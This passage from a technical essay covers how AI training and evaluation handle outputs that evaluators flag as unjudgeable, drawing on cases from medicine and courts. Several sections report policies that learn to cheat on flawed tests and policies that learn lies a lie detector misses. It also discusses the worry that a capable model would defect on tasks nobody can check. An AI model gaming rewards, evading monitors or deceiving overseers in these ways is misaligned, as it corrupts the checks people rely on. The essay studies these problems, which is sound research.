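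*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an abstract that appears to describe an intermediate stage of this work, reports that the best interventions performed about as well as training without the flaw, with no significant rise in cheating. The later paper concludes more cautiously that no method fully removed cheating without some loss of performance.

### Easier problems, less cheating

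One result favours exclusion for a different reason. Wong and colleagues compared their standard training set, on which the untrained model solved 20% of problems, with an equally large set of easier problems, on which it solved 49%. Without a monitor, the model cheated in 60% of runs on the easier set, compared with 100% on the standard set, and it started cheating about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier set made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not simply delayed cheating.

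The rewards may explain why. A successful cheat earns 3.5 points on any problem. If every honest attempt compiles, honest attempts average 0.5 + 3 × 0.20 = 1.1 points on the standard set and about 2.0 on the easier one, so cheating has a smaller advantage on the easier set. Difficulty also matters when there is a monitor. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time and a penalty of 3 points, the researchers put the expected reward at 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for honest attempts if the model solves 35% of problems. By the same arithmetic, cheating has the higher expected reward on any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time.

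Exclusion usually removes hard tasks, so it could remove some of the strongest incentives to cheat. Training on easier problems also didn't seem to hurt performance on harder ones. On the same test problems, models trained on the easier set scored about four points higher than those trained on the standard set.

The comparison with exclusion is imperfect because the researchers replaced hard problems with easy ones and kept the set the same size, whereas exclusion shrinks it. They also defined difficulty by how often the model succeeded, and a program could check every problem apart from the deliberate flaw. The finding did not hold in a third environment, where the model wrote short biographies and cheated by inventing facts. There, using a probe with both easier prompts and dropping gave slightly worse results than leaving out either change.

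### Sending flagged answers to a better judge

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a form of deferral. They built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one. A lie detector used a model's internal activations to flag suspicious replies, which went to more expensive labellers who could recognise a lie. Cheaper labellers, who tended to prefer lies, judged the rest. The labellers were simulated, with a fixed reward of 1 for a truthful reply, −1 for a lie the detector caught and 2 for a lie it missed.

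If a policy could not tell which lies the detector would catch, honesty would earn more under these rewards with any reasonably good detector. A lie earns 2 − 3T on average, where T is the share of lies that the detector catches, so lying beats honesty only if T is below one third. The trained policies lied much more than this predicts. When the policy was trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs, its deception rate exceeded 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies. It had evidently learned to produce lies that the detector missed.

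Three of the trained policies show how much the conditions mattered. The reinforcement learning method here is GRPO, which compares several of the policy's outputs for each prompt.

| Training method | Lies the detector caught during labelling | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 93% |
| Direct preference optimization | 82% | 15% |

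The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave deceptive answers 22% of the time, so two of these policies were more honest than it was.

Cundy and Gleave identify three conditions that favour honesty. The first is a detector that catches most lies, preferably over 90%. The second is a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted reference model (KL regularization). With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, deception fell towards zero as this penalty grew and reached around 90% when it was weak. The third is training on a fixed set of replies, as direct preference optimization does. This method kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates, probably because the policy could not generate new replies during training and learn which ones escaped detection.

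This last finding qualifies the worked example, in which imitating approved outputs removed flagged outputs fastest. A policy that learns from a fixed set can only copy the outputs in that set that avoided the flag. Flag avoidance is harder to contain when a policy learns from its own outputs, because it can find new ways to avoid the flag.

In a preliminary variant, Cundy and Gleave skipped the costlier labellers and treated every flagged reply as a lie. They estimated this would save 48,600 expensive judgements in a typical setup. Results were similar while the detector caught between 50% and 90% of lies, but above that, deception began to rise again. Catching nearly every lie requires a low threshold, which also flags many truthful replies. Penalising those replies may have given the reward model extra information about what triggers the detector, separately from what makes a reply untrue.

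For competence flags, the comparison suggests that a second judgement not only recovers a lost label but can also separate good flagged outputs from bad ones. The reward then depends on quality rather than on whatever triggers the flag, as it does when the flag itself counts as the verdict. But the costlier labellers in this simulation were always right, the starting model was already fairly honest, and the experiment covered only one dataset, in which the conversation contained enough information to tell whether a reply was true. A second evaluator given a flagged forty-page proof may be slower and more expensive than the first and still get it wrong.

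## How exclusion distorts the measured score

Developers also use evaluators' judgements to test models, and they often leave flagged items out of the score. Leaving them out of a test doesn't change the policy, but it changes what the score means. A score of 95% then means that 95% of the outputs evaluators could judge were correct. It doesn't show for certain how many of the rest were correct.

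### The range of possible scores

Let c be the coverage, a the accuracy on the kept items, and u the unknown accuracy on the flagged ones. The accuracy on all items is

A = c × a + (1 − c) × u

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, A lies between ca and ca + (1 − c). If evaluators judge 725 of 1,000 outputs, as in the earlier example, and find 95% of them correct, overall accuracy is between 69% and 96%.

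This range is 1 − c wide, here 27.5 percentage points, however well the policy does on the kept items. A larger test with the same coverage doesn't narrow it. The usual error bar for 95% correct on 725 items is about 1.6 points either way, so a reader who sees only it will badly underestimate the uncertainty.

The reported score exceeds overall accuracy by (1 − c)(a − u), where c is the share of items scored, a is the policy's accuracy on those items, and u is its accuracy on the flagged items. Suppose the score is 95% and evaluators flag about 27% of items. If the policy gets 40% of the flagged items right, overall accuracy is 80%, and the score overstates it by 15 points. Depending on accuracy on the flagged items, the score could understate overall accuracy by at most 1.4 points or overstate it by as much as 26.

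These bounds assume that the kept judgements are correct. In the earlier example, 31 of the 725 kept labels were wrong. If we don't know in which direction they were wrong, the range widens to between 66% and 99%.

### A steady score with falling coverage

Suppose a developer tests successive models and reports 95% each time, while evaluators can judge a smaller and smaller share of the outputs.

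| Coverage | Reported score | Guaranteed minimum | Possible maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 86% | 96% |
| 75% | 95% | 71% | 96% |
| 60% | 95% | 57% | 97% |

If each model got half of its flagged items right, overall accuracy fell from 91% to 77% between the first row and the last, while the reported score stayed the same. Coverage could fall like this because tasks get longer, or because better models write answers that are harder to tell apart, as Meta's annotators seem to have found with Llama 2.

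The score can also rise without any improvement. Suppose a policy gets 81 of 100 tasks right and 9 recognisably wrong, and evaluators flag the other 10. Its score is 81 out of 90, or 90%. If later training replaces six of the recognisable failures with ones that nobody can judge, the score becomes 81 out of 84, or 96%. Some ways of dropping flagged outputs push a policy towards such failures, as the last section explained. The guaranteed minimum stays at 81% because it counts only outputs judged right as successes.

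Low coverage also limits what a developer can prove by comparing models. One model is certainly better than another only if its lowest possible score on the full set is above the other's highest possible score. If the first model scores 95% at 90% coverage, no score at 60% coverage could prove that a second model is better, since even a perfect score on the kept items could mean only 60% on the full set. To prove that the second model is worse, its score on the kept items would have to be below about 76%.

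### The same problem in courts

Selective labels, described earlier as a problem for training, are also a problem for testing. A court that refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have reoffended. Suppose a court releases 60 of 100 defendants, and 48 of those released do not reoffend. A tool that predicts no reoffending is right about 80% of the released defendants, but its accuracy across all 100 could be anywhere from 48% to 88%.

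Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate performance where it matters most, for instance if the people denied bail would not have reoffended. In that case, a tool that agreed with the judges about those people would be wrong about all of them, but the recorded outcomes would not show the errors.

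Their paper studies the trade-off between an algorithm's accuracy and its fairness to different groups. Under the conditions that reweighting needs, they can determine the trade-off exactly. If they assume nothing about the selection, they get a range of possible answers. This approach is similar to Charles Manski's 1989 work, and the accuracy range above is a simple case of it.

Most flagged outputs, such as a long proof, are already right or wrong, and a better evaluator might find out which. How a detained defendant would have behaved on release, by contrast, can't be observed at any cost, because the release never happened.

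### Patients with no observed outcome

Many cardiac arrest survivors reach hospital in a coma, and their doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to test prediction models when so many outcomes are missing.

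The paper's data covered 2,497 patients at one American medical centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 1,068 had a usable outcome: 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 342 had a poor outcome. The paper calls the other 1,429 (57%) uncertain cases: 867 died after doctors withdrew life support, and organ failure or another arrest cut short the treatment of the remaining 562. With coverage of 43%, a model that was correct for 90% of the patients with known outcomes could be correct for between 38% and 96% of all patients.

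For an earlier study, experts read an anonymised summary of each uncertain case and estimated the patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. Each case had three to five estimates, on a seven-step scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not". Shen and colleagues converted each step to a probability, generally the top of its range, and averaged the results. Most individual estimates were 1% or lower.

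The researchers trained some models only on patients with known outcomes, using routine information such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain. Other models also learned to match the experts' averages. The researchers tested every model on patients it had not trained on, with three measures:

- AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who recovered above a random patient who did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.
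- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better.
- For uncertain cases, the researchers took the average gap between a model's prediction and the experts' estimate.

| Model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Gap from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, known outcomes only | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
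| Decision trees, with expert estimates | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| Neural network, known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, moderate use of estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, strong use of estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

A hospital that compared the models by AUROC would find almost no difference between them, but their predictions for uncertain cases differed from the experts' estimates by 5 to 41 percentage points. The models trained only on known outcomes gave uncertain patients a much better chance of recovery than the experts did. One likely reason is that 68% of the patients in their training data had recovered.

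The last model came close to the experts partly by lowering its predictions overall, including for patients who recovered. Its Brier score of 0.407 is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving every patient a 50% chance. Shen and colleagues therefore present a trade-off between matching the experts and predicting outcomes accurately, and do not name a best model.

They also stress that the experts' estimates are not ground truth. Researchers in this field worry about self-fulfilling prophecies, in which a pessimistic judgement leads doctors to limit treatment, so nobody sees a recovery that would have proved it wrong. If the reviewing experts shared that pessimism, some of the models' seemingly optimistic predictions could be justified. The results show that the models' predictions differ widely for patients whom the standard test leaves out, but they don't show which model is right.

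Counting every uncertain patient as a bad outcome, as some earlier studies did, does not solve the problem. According to the paper, classifiers trained that way largely learn when doctors tended to limit treatment rather than a patient's real chance of recovery. Scoring every flagged output as a failure has a similar flaw, because the score then partly measures the evaluators' limits.

### Unreadable heart scans

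Doctors can look for narrowed heart arteries with a CT scan instead of threading a catheter to the heart, but some scans are unreadable. The usual results table has two rows, for positive and negative scans, and two columns, for patients with and without the disease, so it has no place for an unreadable scan. Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey (2012), in *Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach*, asked whether adding a third row would give a more accurate picture.

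Schuetz and colleagues found 120 eligible studies, which handled unreadable scans in very different ways. Only 26 of them, with 2,298 patients, reported enough to calculate the results both with and without those scans. Every patient also had the catheter examination, so the researchers could count an unreadable scan as a missed case if the patient had the disease and as a false alarm if not. Including the unreadable scans lowered sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the scan identifies, from 98.2% to 92.7%, so the share it failed to identify rose from 1.8% to 7.3%. A positive scan also became weaker evidence, since it went from being 9.1 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without to only 4.4 times as likely.

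Ma, Suri and Chu (2014), in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects*, replied that leaving the scans out can be the right choice. If the unreadable scans would have been right as often as the others, both among patients with the disease and among patients without it, then excluding them does not bias sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the scan clears), while counting them as errors makes the scan look worse than it is. In their simplest simulation, where 10% of results were missing at random, excluding the missing results gave almost exactly the right sensitivity and specificity, while counting them as errors understated both by about 12% of their true value. On the same 26 studies, they estimated specificity at 87.4% with the unreadable scans excluded and 76.2% with them counted as errors.

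All of their simulations assumed that results were missing at random, so the simulations can't show whether that is true of real scans. If whatever makes some scans unreadable also makes borderline scans easy to misread, excluding the unreadable ones would still overstate the test's accuracy.

The two groups are partly answering different questions. Ma and colleagues estimate how well the scan works when it can be read. A doctor deciding whether to order one also needs to know how often it can't be read, which their figure leaves out. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a 2019 meta-analysis, used the worst-case count.

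The effect can be much larger in patients who are difficult to scan. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* (2025) covers candidates for a heart-valve replacement. Of their 285 vessels, 78 were unreadable. The scan was correct for 87% of the readable vessels, and the formula above puts its accuracy for all 285 between 63% and 91%. When the researchers included the unreadable vessels, accuracy was 66%, close to the bottom of that range. The other published figures suggest that they counted unreadable vessels as diseased, which would have been correct for fewer than ten of the 78.

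Unreadable scans are only partly comparable to flagged AI outputs. An unreadable scan gives no test result to compare with the known truth, so counting it as a failure of the test is reasonable for some purposes. A flagged output is an answer whose quality the evaluator couldn't judge, and it may be good. Scoring it as a failure gives a lower bound on the policy's score rather than an estimate of the policy's quality.

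### Work that never enters the test

When evaluators flag items, the number excluded is at least known. But a type of task that nobody can grade cheaply usually never becomes a test item, so there are no flags from which to calculate coverage or bounds on the score.

Critics have raised this objection against the time horizon, a widely cited measure of AI progress from the research organisation METR. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The researchers timed experts on two existing task sets, RE-Bench and HCAST, and on 66 new, shorter tasks. They found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

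*Benchmarking Real Work* argues that these tasks underrepresent fuzzy, hard-to-evaluate work. Long projects probably contain more of it than short ones, so the problem would be worst where the claims based on the measure are most striking. The post adds that models tend to be much better at tasks where they can check their own progress. Such tasks are easier to grade and make good training environments, so a test made up of them will tend to overestimate ability. The post offers only anecdotal support for the claim that models do worse on manually graded tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* similarly argues that the need for quick automatic grading restricts benchmarks in general to "clean" and closed-ended tasks.

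METR accepts much of this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the original paper's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. The list includes automatic scoring, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgements. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors concedes that selection bias is possible. He says the problem is hard to avoid because anything a program can grade can become a training environment. A gradable test would therefore have to be more realistic than the environments AI developers build to avoid overestimating real-world performance.

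His defence is that the rate of improvement matters more than any single model's horizon. A constant bias would not affect that rate. If real work always had a horizon one-tenth as long as the test suite's, both horizons would still double at the same pace. The paper has some evidence for this, which *The length of horizons* quotes. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar pace on more and less messy tasks. The post replies that the suite contains no very messy tasks. METR estimates in the paper that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 on its 16-point messiness scale.

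METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR computes the interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks in the suite, so it can't reflect uncertainty about kinds of work that the suite lacks.

In a separate study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR measured part of the gap between automatic grading and human judgement. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that a program grades by running tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing who had written any of the changes. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so the researchers expressed every result as a percentage of that baseline.

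About half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some of these had poor code quality, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem. On the adjusted scale, the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 points below their benchmark score. The tests covered every task, so the score left out the aspects of quality that tests can't check. An earlier, smaller review by METR (2025) found that none of the agent-written changes it examined could be accepted as they stood, and estimated that those that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of human work on average.

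In the newer study, acceptance by the maintainers improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, which would mean that the bias was growing. METR calls this only suggestive. The difference is not significant at the usual 5% level, and it shrinks to 4.1 points, well within the noise, if the analysis includes only the best model at each date. The evidence for the gap itself is much stronger, though it comes from one benchmark, three projects and models from 2024 and 2025. Each model also had one attempt and no feedback, which human programmers normally get, so METR does not claim that the models could not meet the standard.

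### What to report alongside the score

A report that excludes flagged items should give the coverage and the range of possible scores next to the main result, and break both down by difficulty. The table does this for the earlier 1,000-task example, using invented scores for the kept tasks.

| | Tasks | Flag rate | Score on kept tasks | Range for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 700 | 5% | 98% | 93% to 98% |
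| Hard | 300 | 80% | 62% | 12% to 92% |
| All | 1,000 | 27.5% | 95% | 69% to 96% |

The second-to-last row shows that almost all of the uncertainty about the policy concerns hard tasks, on which the test provides very little evidence. A reader who saw only the last row might conclude just that the policy is good and that some uncertainty remains.

The breakdown also lets readers apply their own assumptions. For example, if flagged outputs are right no more often than judged ones of the same difficulty, overall accuracy is at most 87%, 8 points below the reported score. That assumption could be wrong, since evaluators may flag good answers more often than bad ones, as in an earlier example, but readers who have the figures can decide whether it is plausible.

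The difficulty ratings should come from an independent measure, such as how long experts take over a task, rather than from the flags or the policy's own results. Otherwise "hard" may just mean "flagged", and the flag rate by difficulty will be uninformative. Comparisons between models need a separate flag rate for each model, because evaluators may flag one model's answers to a task but not another's. Scoring both models only on tasks where evaluators judged both answers makes the comparison fairer but lowers coverage further.

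If a test suite leaves out ungradable work from the start, its developer can't report coverage without first defining the full set of tasks the suite is meant to represent. METR acknowledges in its note that the distribution behind its own suite is "not super well-defined". Without that definition, a developer can still list the kinds of work that were too hard to grade and say how many proposed tasks it dropped for that reason. Narrowing the range takes new information about the flagged items, such as a stronger evaluator's judgments of a random sample.

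## Alternatives to exclusion and what they cost

Instead of dropping a flagged item or guessing its label, a developer can pay for better information about the item or use it in a way that depends less on its label. Which of these is possible depends on whether another evaluator can judge the item, several experts can each judge part of it, or nobody can judge it.

### Sending items to someone who can judge

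The simplest alternative is to defer flagged items to a better or more expensive evaluator. Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) did this on a fairly large scale in *VA-Judger*. To build a reward model for AI systems that generate video with sound, they needed judgments of which of two clips better fitted a text prompt. They first compared their cheap evaluator, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human judges on two samples of 200 pairs.

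Gemini agreed with people on 80% of easy pairs, which came from two generators of clearly different quality. It agreed with them on 60% of hard pairs, where chance would give about 50%. The clips in each hard pair differed only in small ways because they came from one generator run twice on the same prompt. The team therefore used Gemini's verdicts for the 4,390 easy pairs and had people label all 9,146 hard ones.

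Gemini had not flagged anything. The researchers found its limit by testing it, then deferred the whole category, including the pairs on which it would have been confidently wrong. Such a test can be small. With 200 pairs, the 60% figure is accurate to within about 7 points, which is enough to show that Gemini was much less reliable on hard pairs.

The human judges chose the better clip and marked the qualities that decided their choice, such as the sound or the match with the prompt. The first stages of training needed written explanations, which the judges had not supplied, so Gemini wrote them. The team kept an explanation only if it favored the clip the judge had chosen, followed the required format and gave that clip a higher score on every quality the judge had marked. Just under half of the explanations, 4,436, passed.

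This second filter is a form of exclusion, and it probably removed the pairs that Gemini found hardest. But the team still had the human verdicts, and the final reinforcement learning stage used 9,136 of them, leaving out only the ten pairs for which the judge had marked no usable quality.

On new hard pairs, the finished reward model agreed with people 66.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the model it started from. On clips from five generators that it had not trained on, agreement was 63.4%, up from 55.0%. Huang and colleagues then used the reward model to train a video generator. Twenty people compared three versions of that generator on 200 prompts and chose the new one 62.3% of the time, a version trained on automatic quality measures 27.6% of the time, and the original 10.1% of the time. The researchers don't report results for a reward model trained without the hard pairs, so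 we can't tell how much of the gain came from deferring them.

Deferral was also unusually easy here because the reward model was meant to predict which clip people prefer. People's verdicts were therefore the right standard by definition, as they would not be for a proof.

A shortage of experts also creates a queue. If evaluators flag 275 items a week and experts can judge 200, the backlog grows by 75 items a week. After 20 weeks it holds 1,500, and a newly flagged item waits seven and a half weeks. By then the policy may write quite different answers, so the label is less useful for correcting it, though it can still help to train a reward model. Judging every flagged item would also be expensive. At the $250 an hour that Yasunaga and colleagues paid their experts, and an hour for each item, a week's 275 items would cost $68,750.

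If the experts take the quickest items first, they may never reach the long proofs, and the developer will have excluded those proofs without deciding to. Choosing items from the queue at random avoids this bias, though most of the queue still goes unjudged. For the items experts do judge, deferral makes the reward depend on quality rather than on the flag, as the simulated lie-detector experiment suggested.

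### When experts can only rule answers out

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them, but experts may still know that a particular answer is wrong. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial labels.

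One method applies to multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to one expert's field. For each question, the developer picks one of the experts at random and asks whether the option in their field is correct. If the expert says yes, the question gets an ordinary label, and if not, it gets a partial label that rules out only that option. Because the expert is chosen at random, each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out.

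Let K be the number of options, A the model's true accuracy, and q the share of partially labelled questions on which the model avoided the option that the expert ruled out. A right answer always avoids it. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, so it avoids the ruled-out one with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Therefore

q = A + (1 − A) × (K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

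If a model avoids the ruled-out answer on 90% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Nobody has to know the right answers to make this estimate.

Partial labels contain less information than ordinary ones, so the developer needs more of them. Matching the precision of n ordinary labels takes n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) partial ones, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. For every 100 ordinary labels, that is about 386 partial ones with four options and 70% accuracy, and 7,100 with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

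A developer with both ordinary and partial labels can combine the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. In the four-option case, 100 ordinary labels give a standard error of 4.6 points and 300 partial labels give 5.2. The best combination gives 3.4.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers. The table shows a language model's estimated accuracy and the average standard deviation in points.

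| Test | Ordinary labels only | Partial labels only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 |
| Japanese company reports, 16 industries | 19.4% ± 7.1 | 10.8% ± 16.5 | 18.0% ± 6.5 |
| Medical abstracts, sorted by disease | 70.4% ± 1.0 | 68.8% ± 1.1 | 69.7% ± 0.7 |

In the first row, the ordinary and partial estimates each used 300 labels, and the combined estimate added more partial labels. In the other rows, there were K − 1 partial labels for each ordinary one, or 15 for the company reports. Fifteen was far too few for a test with so many options and such low accuracy, and the estimate from partial labels alone was almost useless.

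Yin and colleagues also used partial labels to guide two programs that automatically search for better ways to arrange a language model's work on a task. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests. The researchers tried two ways of scoring with partial labels and reported the better one, which somewhat inflates the result. The search changed how the systems used a model but did not retrain the model.

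In these experiments, the researchers generated the partial labels from the known answers instead of collecting them from experts, so every label was correct. Real experts make mistakes, and the formula magnifies them. If 5% of the partial labels in the four-option example ruled out the correct answer, the model would avoid the ruled-out option only 87% of the time, and the formula would estimate its accuracy at 61% when the truth is 70%. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or uncertain and that their fields may overlap, and they point to other research on correcting for such problems.

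The method also needs a fixed list of options. The researchers suggest that some open-ended work can fit this format, for example when engineers each confirm that a bug is not in their part of a product. A proof or a strategy memo has no such list. A reviewer can still say that one step of a proof is certainly wrong, but if developers collect only those rejections, bad proofs will receive labels and good ones won't. Yin and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing the expert at random and recording both yes and no answers.

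### Judging a random sample

If a developer can't afford to have every flagged item judged, an expert can judge a random sample of them. In the earlier test, evaluators flagged 275 of 1,000 outputs and found 95% of the rest correct. Suppose an expert judges 30 of the 275, chosen at random, and finds 18 correct.

The estimated accuracy on the flagged items is 18/30, or 60%. The variance of a share estimated from n labels is A(1 − A)/n, which gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/30), about 9 points, and a 95% margin of about 18 points either way. Accuracy on all 1,000 outputs is then

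0.725 × 95% + 0.275 × 60% = 85%

give or take about 5 points, because the uncertainty about the flagged items affects only 27.5% of the total. Without the audit, the overall score could have been anywhere from 69% to 96%. Thirty judgements have narrowed that range by almost two-thirds, at about a ninth of the cost of judging all 275.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many judgements. With 120 audited items, the margin falls to about 9 points on the flagged group and about 2.5 on the whole test.

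The calculation needs an expert who can judge every item in the sample. If the expert finds 18 correct and 7 wrong but can't judge the other 5, accuracy on the sample is somewhere between 60% and 77%, before allowing for sampling error. Dropping those five and reporting 18 out of 25, or 72%, would repeat the mistake the audit was meant to correct. The developer also has to draw the sample at random, because an expert who chooses the items will probably pick the 30 most readable of the 275.

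An audit can help with training as well as measurement. Every flagged item has the same 30/275 chance of being judged, whatever its kind or quality, so the reweighting described earlier works here, with each audited item counting as about nine flagged ones. The training mixture is then right on average, but a wrong label also counts about nine times, and 30 items are very few for learning how to do hard tasks.

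### Keeping close pairs but training on them differently

Developers often discard pairs of responses that are close in quality, as Llama 3's did, because preference labels on such pairs are unreliable. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, keep these pairs and change the training method. They used UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 pairs in which AI models had rated each response. They measured a pair's difficulty by its margin, the preferred response's rating minus the other's.

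Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest. The policy first trains on the easy pairs by direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. On the roughly 7,400 pairs with a margin below 0.5, it learns to imitate the preferred response and ignores the other. They chose imitation because preference training on two nearly identical responses can lower the probability of both, a failure known as likelihood displacement.

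The method was tested mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The table shows how often a judge model, GPT-4.1, preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are sets of open-ended requests. The length-controlled figure corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
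|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training on all pairs | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| SelectiveDPO, which filters hard pairs out | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% |
| MixDPO, margin below 0.5 counts as hard | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% |
| MixDPO, margin below 1 counts as hard | 6.5% | 25.5% | not reported |
| MixDPO, margin below 1.5 counts as hard | 3.8% | 2.6% | not reported |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 but worst of the three on Arena-Hard, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong. The gain also depended on treating few pairs as hard. At a threshold of 1, imitation replaced preference training on 18,653 pairs, and the length-controlled score fell below that of ordinary preference training. At 1.5, imitation replaced it on 30,653 pairs, about half the set, and the score was almost the same as before any preference training (3.7%).

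SelectiveDPO is an imperfect comparison because it measures difficulty differently. On another version of Llama 3 it scored only 3.3%, against 19.5% for ordinary preference training, which suggests that its settings did not suit that model. A better test of exclusion compares two runs that trained identically on the easy pairs. One then stopped, while the other went on to imitate the preferred responses in the hard pairs. Pang and colleagues report that the second run had a notably higher length-controlled score, and that its score without length control was not much worse.

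"Hard" here means that the AI ratings were close. If two responses are about equally good, imitating either does little harm, even when the label is wrong. An evaluator's competence flag doesn't show that the responses are about equally good, so this method, like training on ties, doesn't extend to flagged pairs.

### Helping the evaluator and relying on transfer for the rest

When no available expert can judge an item, a developer can try to make the evaluator more capable, which researchers call scalable oversight. An AI assistant might point out flaws in an answer, two models might argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, or the evaluator might split a task into smaller parts and judge each one. For items the evaluator still cannot judge, the developer has to rely on the model generalizing from items that were judged.

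Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's Superalignment team, described ways to combine the two approaches in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. In one, people compare outputs with an AI assistant's help, and the developer trains the most capable available model on their judgments to score other outputs. In another, the developer uses assisted evaluation wherever it works and relies on generalization elsewhere, for instance on tasks where checking an answer is no easier than producing it. In a third, the developer trains the policy with one approach and uses the other only to check the result.

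Leike was wary of relying on transfer to tasks that nobody can evaluate, which he called a "leap of faith on generalization". Tests on other tasks and a few very expensive evaluations can provide some evidence that transfer works. But a highly capable model would probably recognise the tasks on which nobody could check it, and he thought this was a particularly natural point for such a model to turn against its developers. He preferred to use generalization for validation, or to reduce the number of human judgements needed for assisted evaluation.

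He also proposed checking a model's claims for consistency. Its answers should agree when someone asks the same question in different ways, its handling of a whole task should match its handling of the parts, and its claims should fit what researchers can learn from its internal workings. A model that passed enough of these checks would be either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar", and each further check makes a lie harder to keep up. The checks don't require anyone to know the right answer, so a developer could apply them to flagged items. They can't catch a model that is honestly and consistently mistaken.

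Assistance may also lead evaluators to stop flagging items they still cannot judge. A fluent explanation that skips over a false step in a difficult proof could convince an evaluator, as persuasive arguments did in the reading experiment. A developer therefore has to test the assistant on difficult items with known answers.

Leike noted that nobody on his team had yet studied whether a reward model trained by weak-to-strong methods would remain reliable when a policy learned to maximise its score. That matters for flagged items, because their scores would all come from extrapolation. In the later experiments on unfamiliar images, strong models often gained little from weak labels, which is another reason for caution.

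### Labels from the model itself

Unsupervised elicitation takes the labels from the policy's own knowledge. It assumes that a model trained on enormous amounts of text already has some idea of which answers are correct, and that the difficulty is getting it to act on that idea. Internal Coherence Maximization is one such method.

It starts with a set of unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct", and looks for the assignment of true and false labels with the highest value of

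α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is how confidently the model can predict each label given all the other claims and their labels. Contradictions are labels that break a simple logical rule, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as true. The constant α sets the balance between the two in the score. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises others while the score improves. The model is then trained on the resulting labels. Because no evaluator judges the items, none are flagged.

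The argument for training a model on its own coherent labels for hard tasks is that reliable labels cost too much, while cheap, unreliable ones teach the policy to exploit the evaluators' mistakes. If the model can learn nearly as much from its own labels as from reliable ones, the developer gets most of the ability without rewarding deception. The weak step is the assumption that the most coherent labels are the true ones.

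Logical rules alone can't establish which labels are correct. If two answers to a sum differ, labelling the first true and the second false breaks no rule, and neither does the reverse. The choice then depends on which pattern the model finds easier to predict. In arithmetic that is probably correctness. In a set of strategy memos it could be how professional the writing sounds, or what most people would say, and choosing labels this way would train the model to prefer that. It also can't supply a concept the model lacks, and when a task has no agreed criterion there may be no single concept to find.

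The developer can test the method only on tasks with known answers. Success on those tasks doesn't guarantee success on flagged items, so the method still depends on transfer from tasks that evaluators can judge, even though it uses no human labels.

### Assuming the worst about unseen rewards

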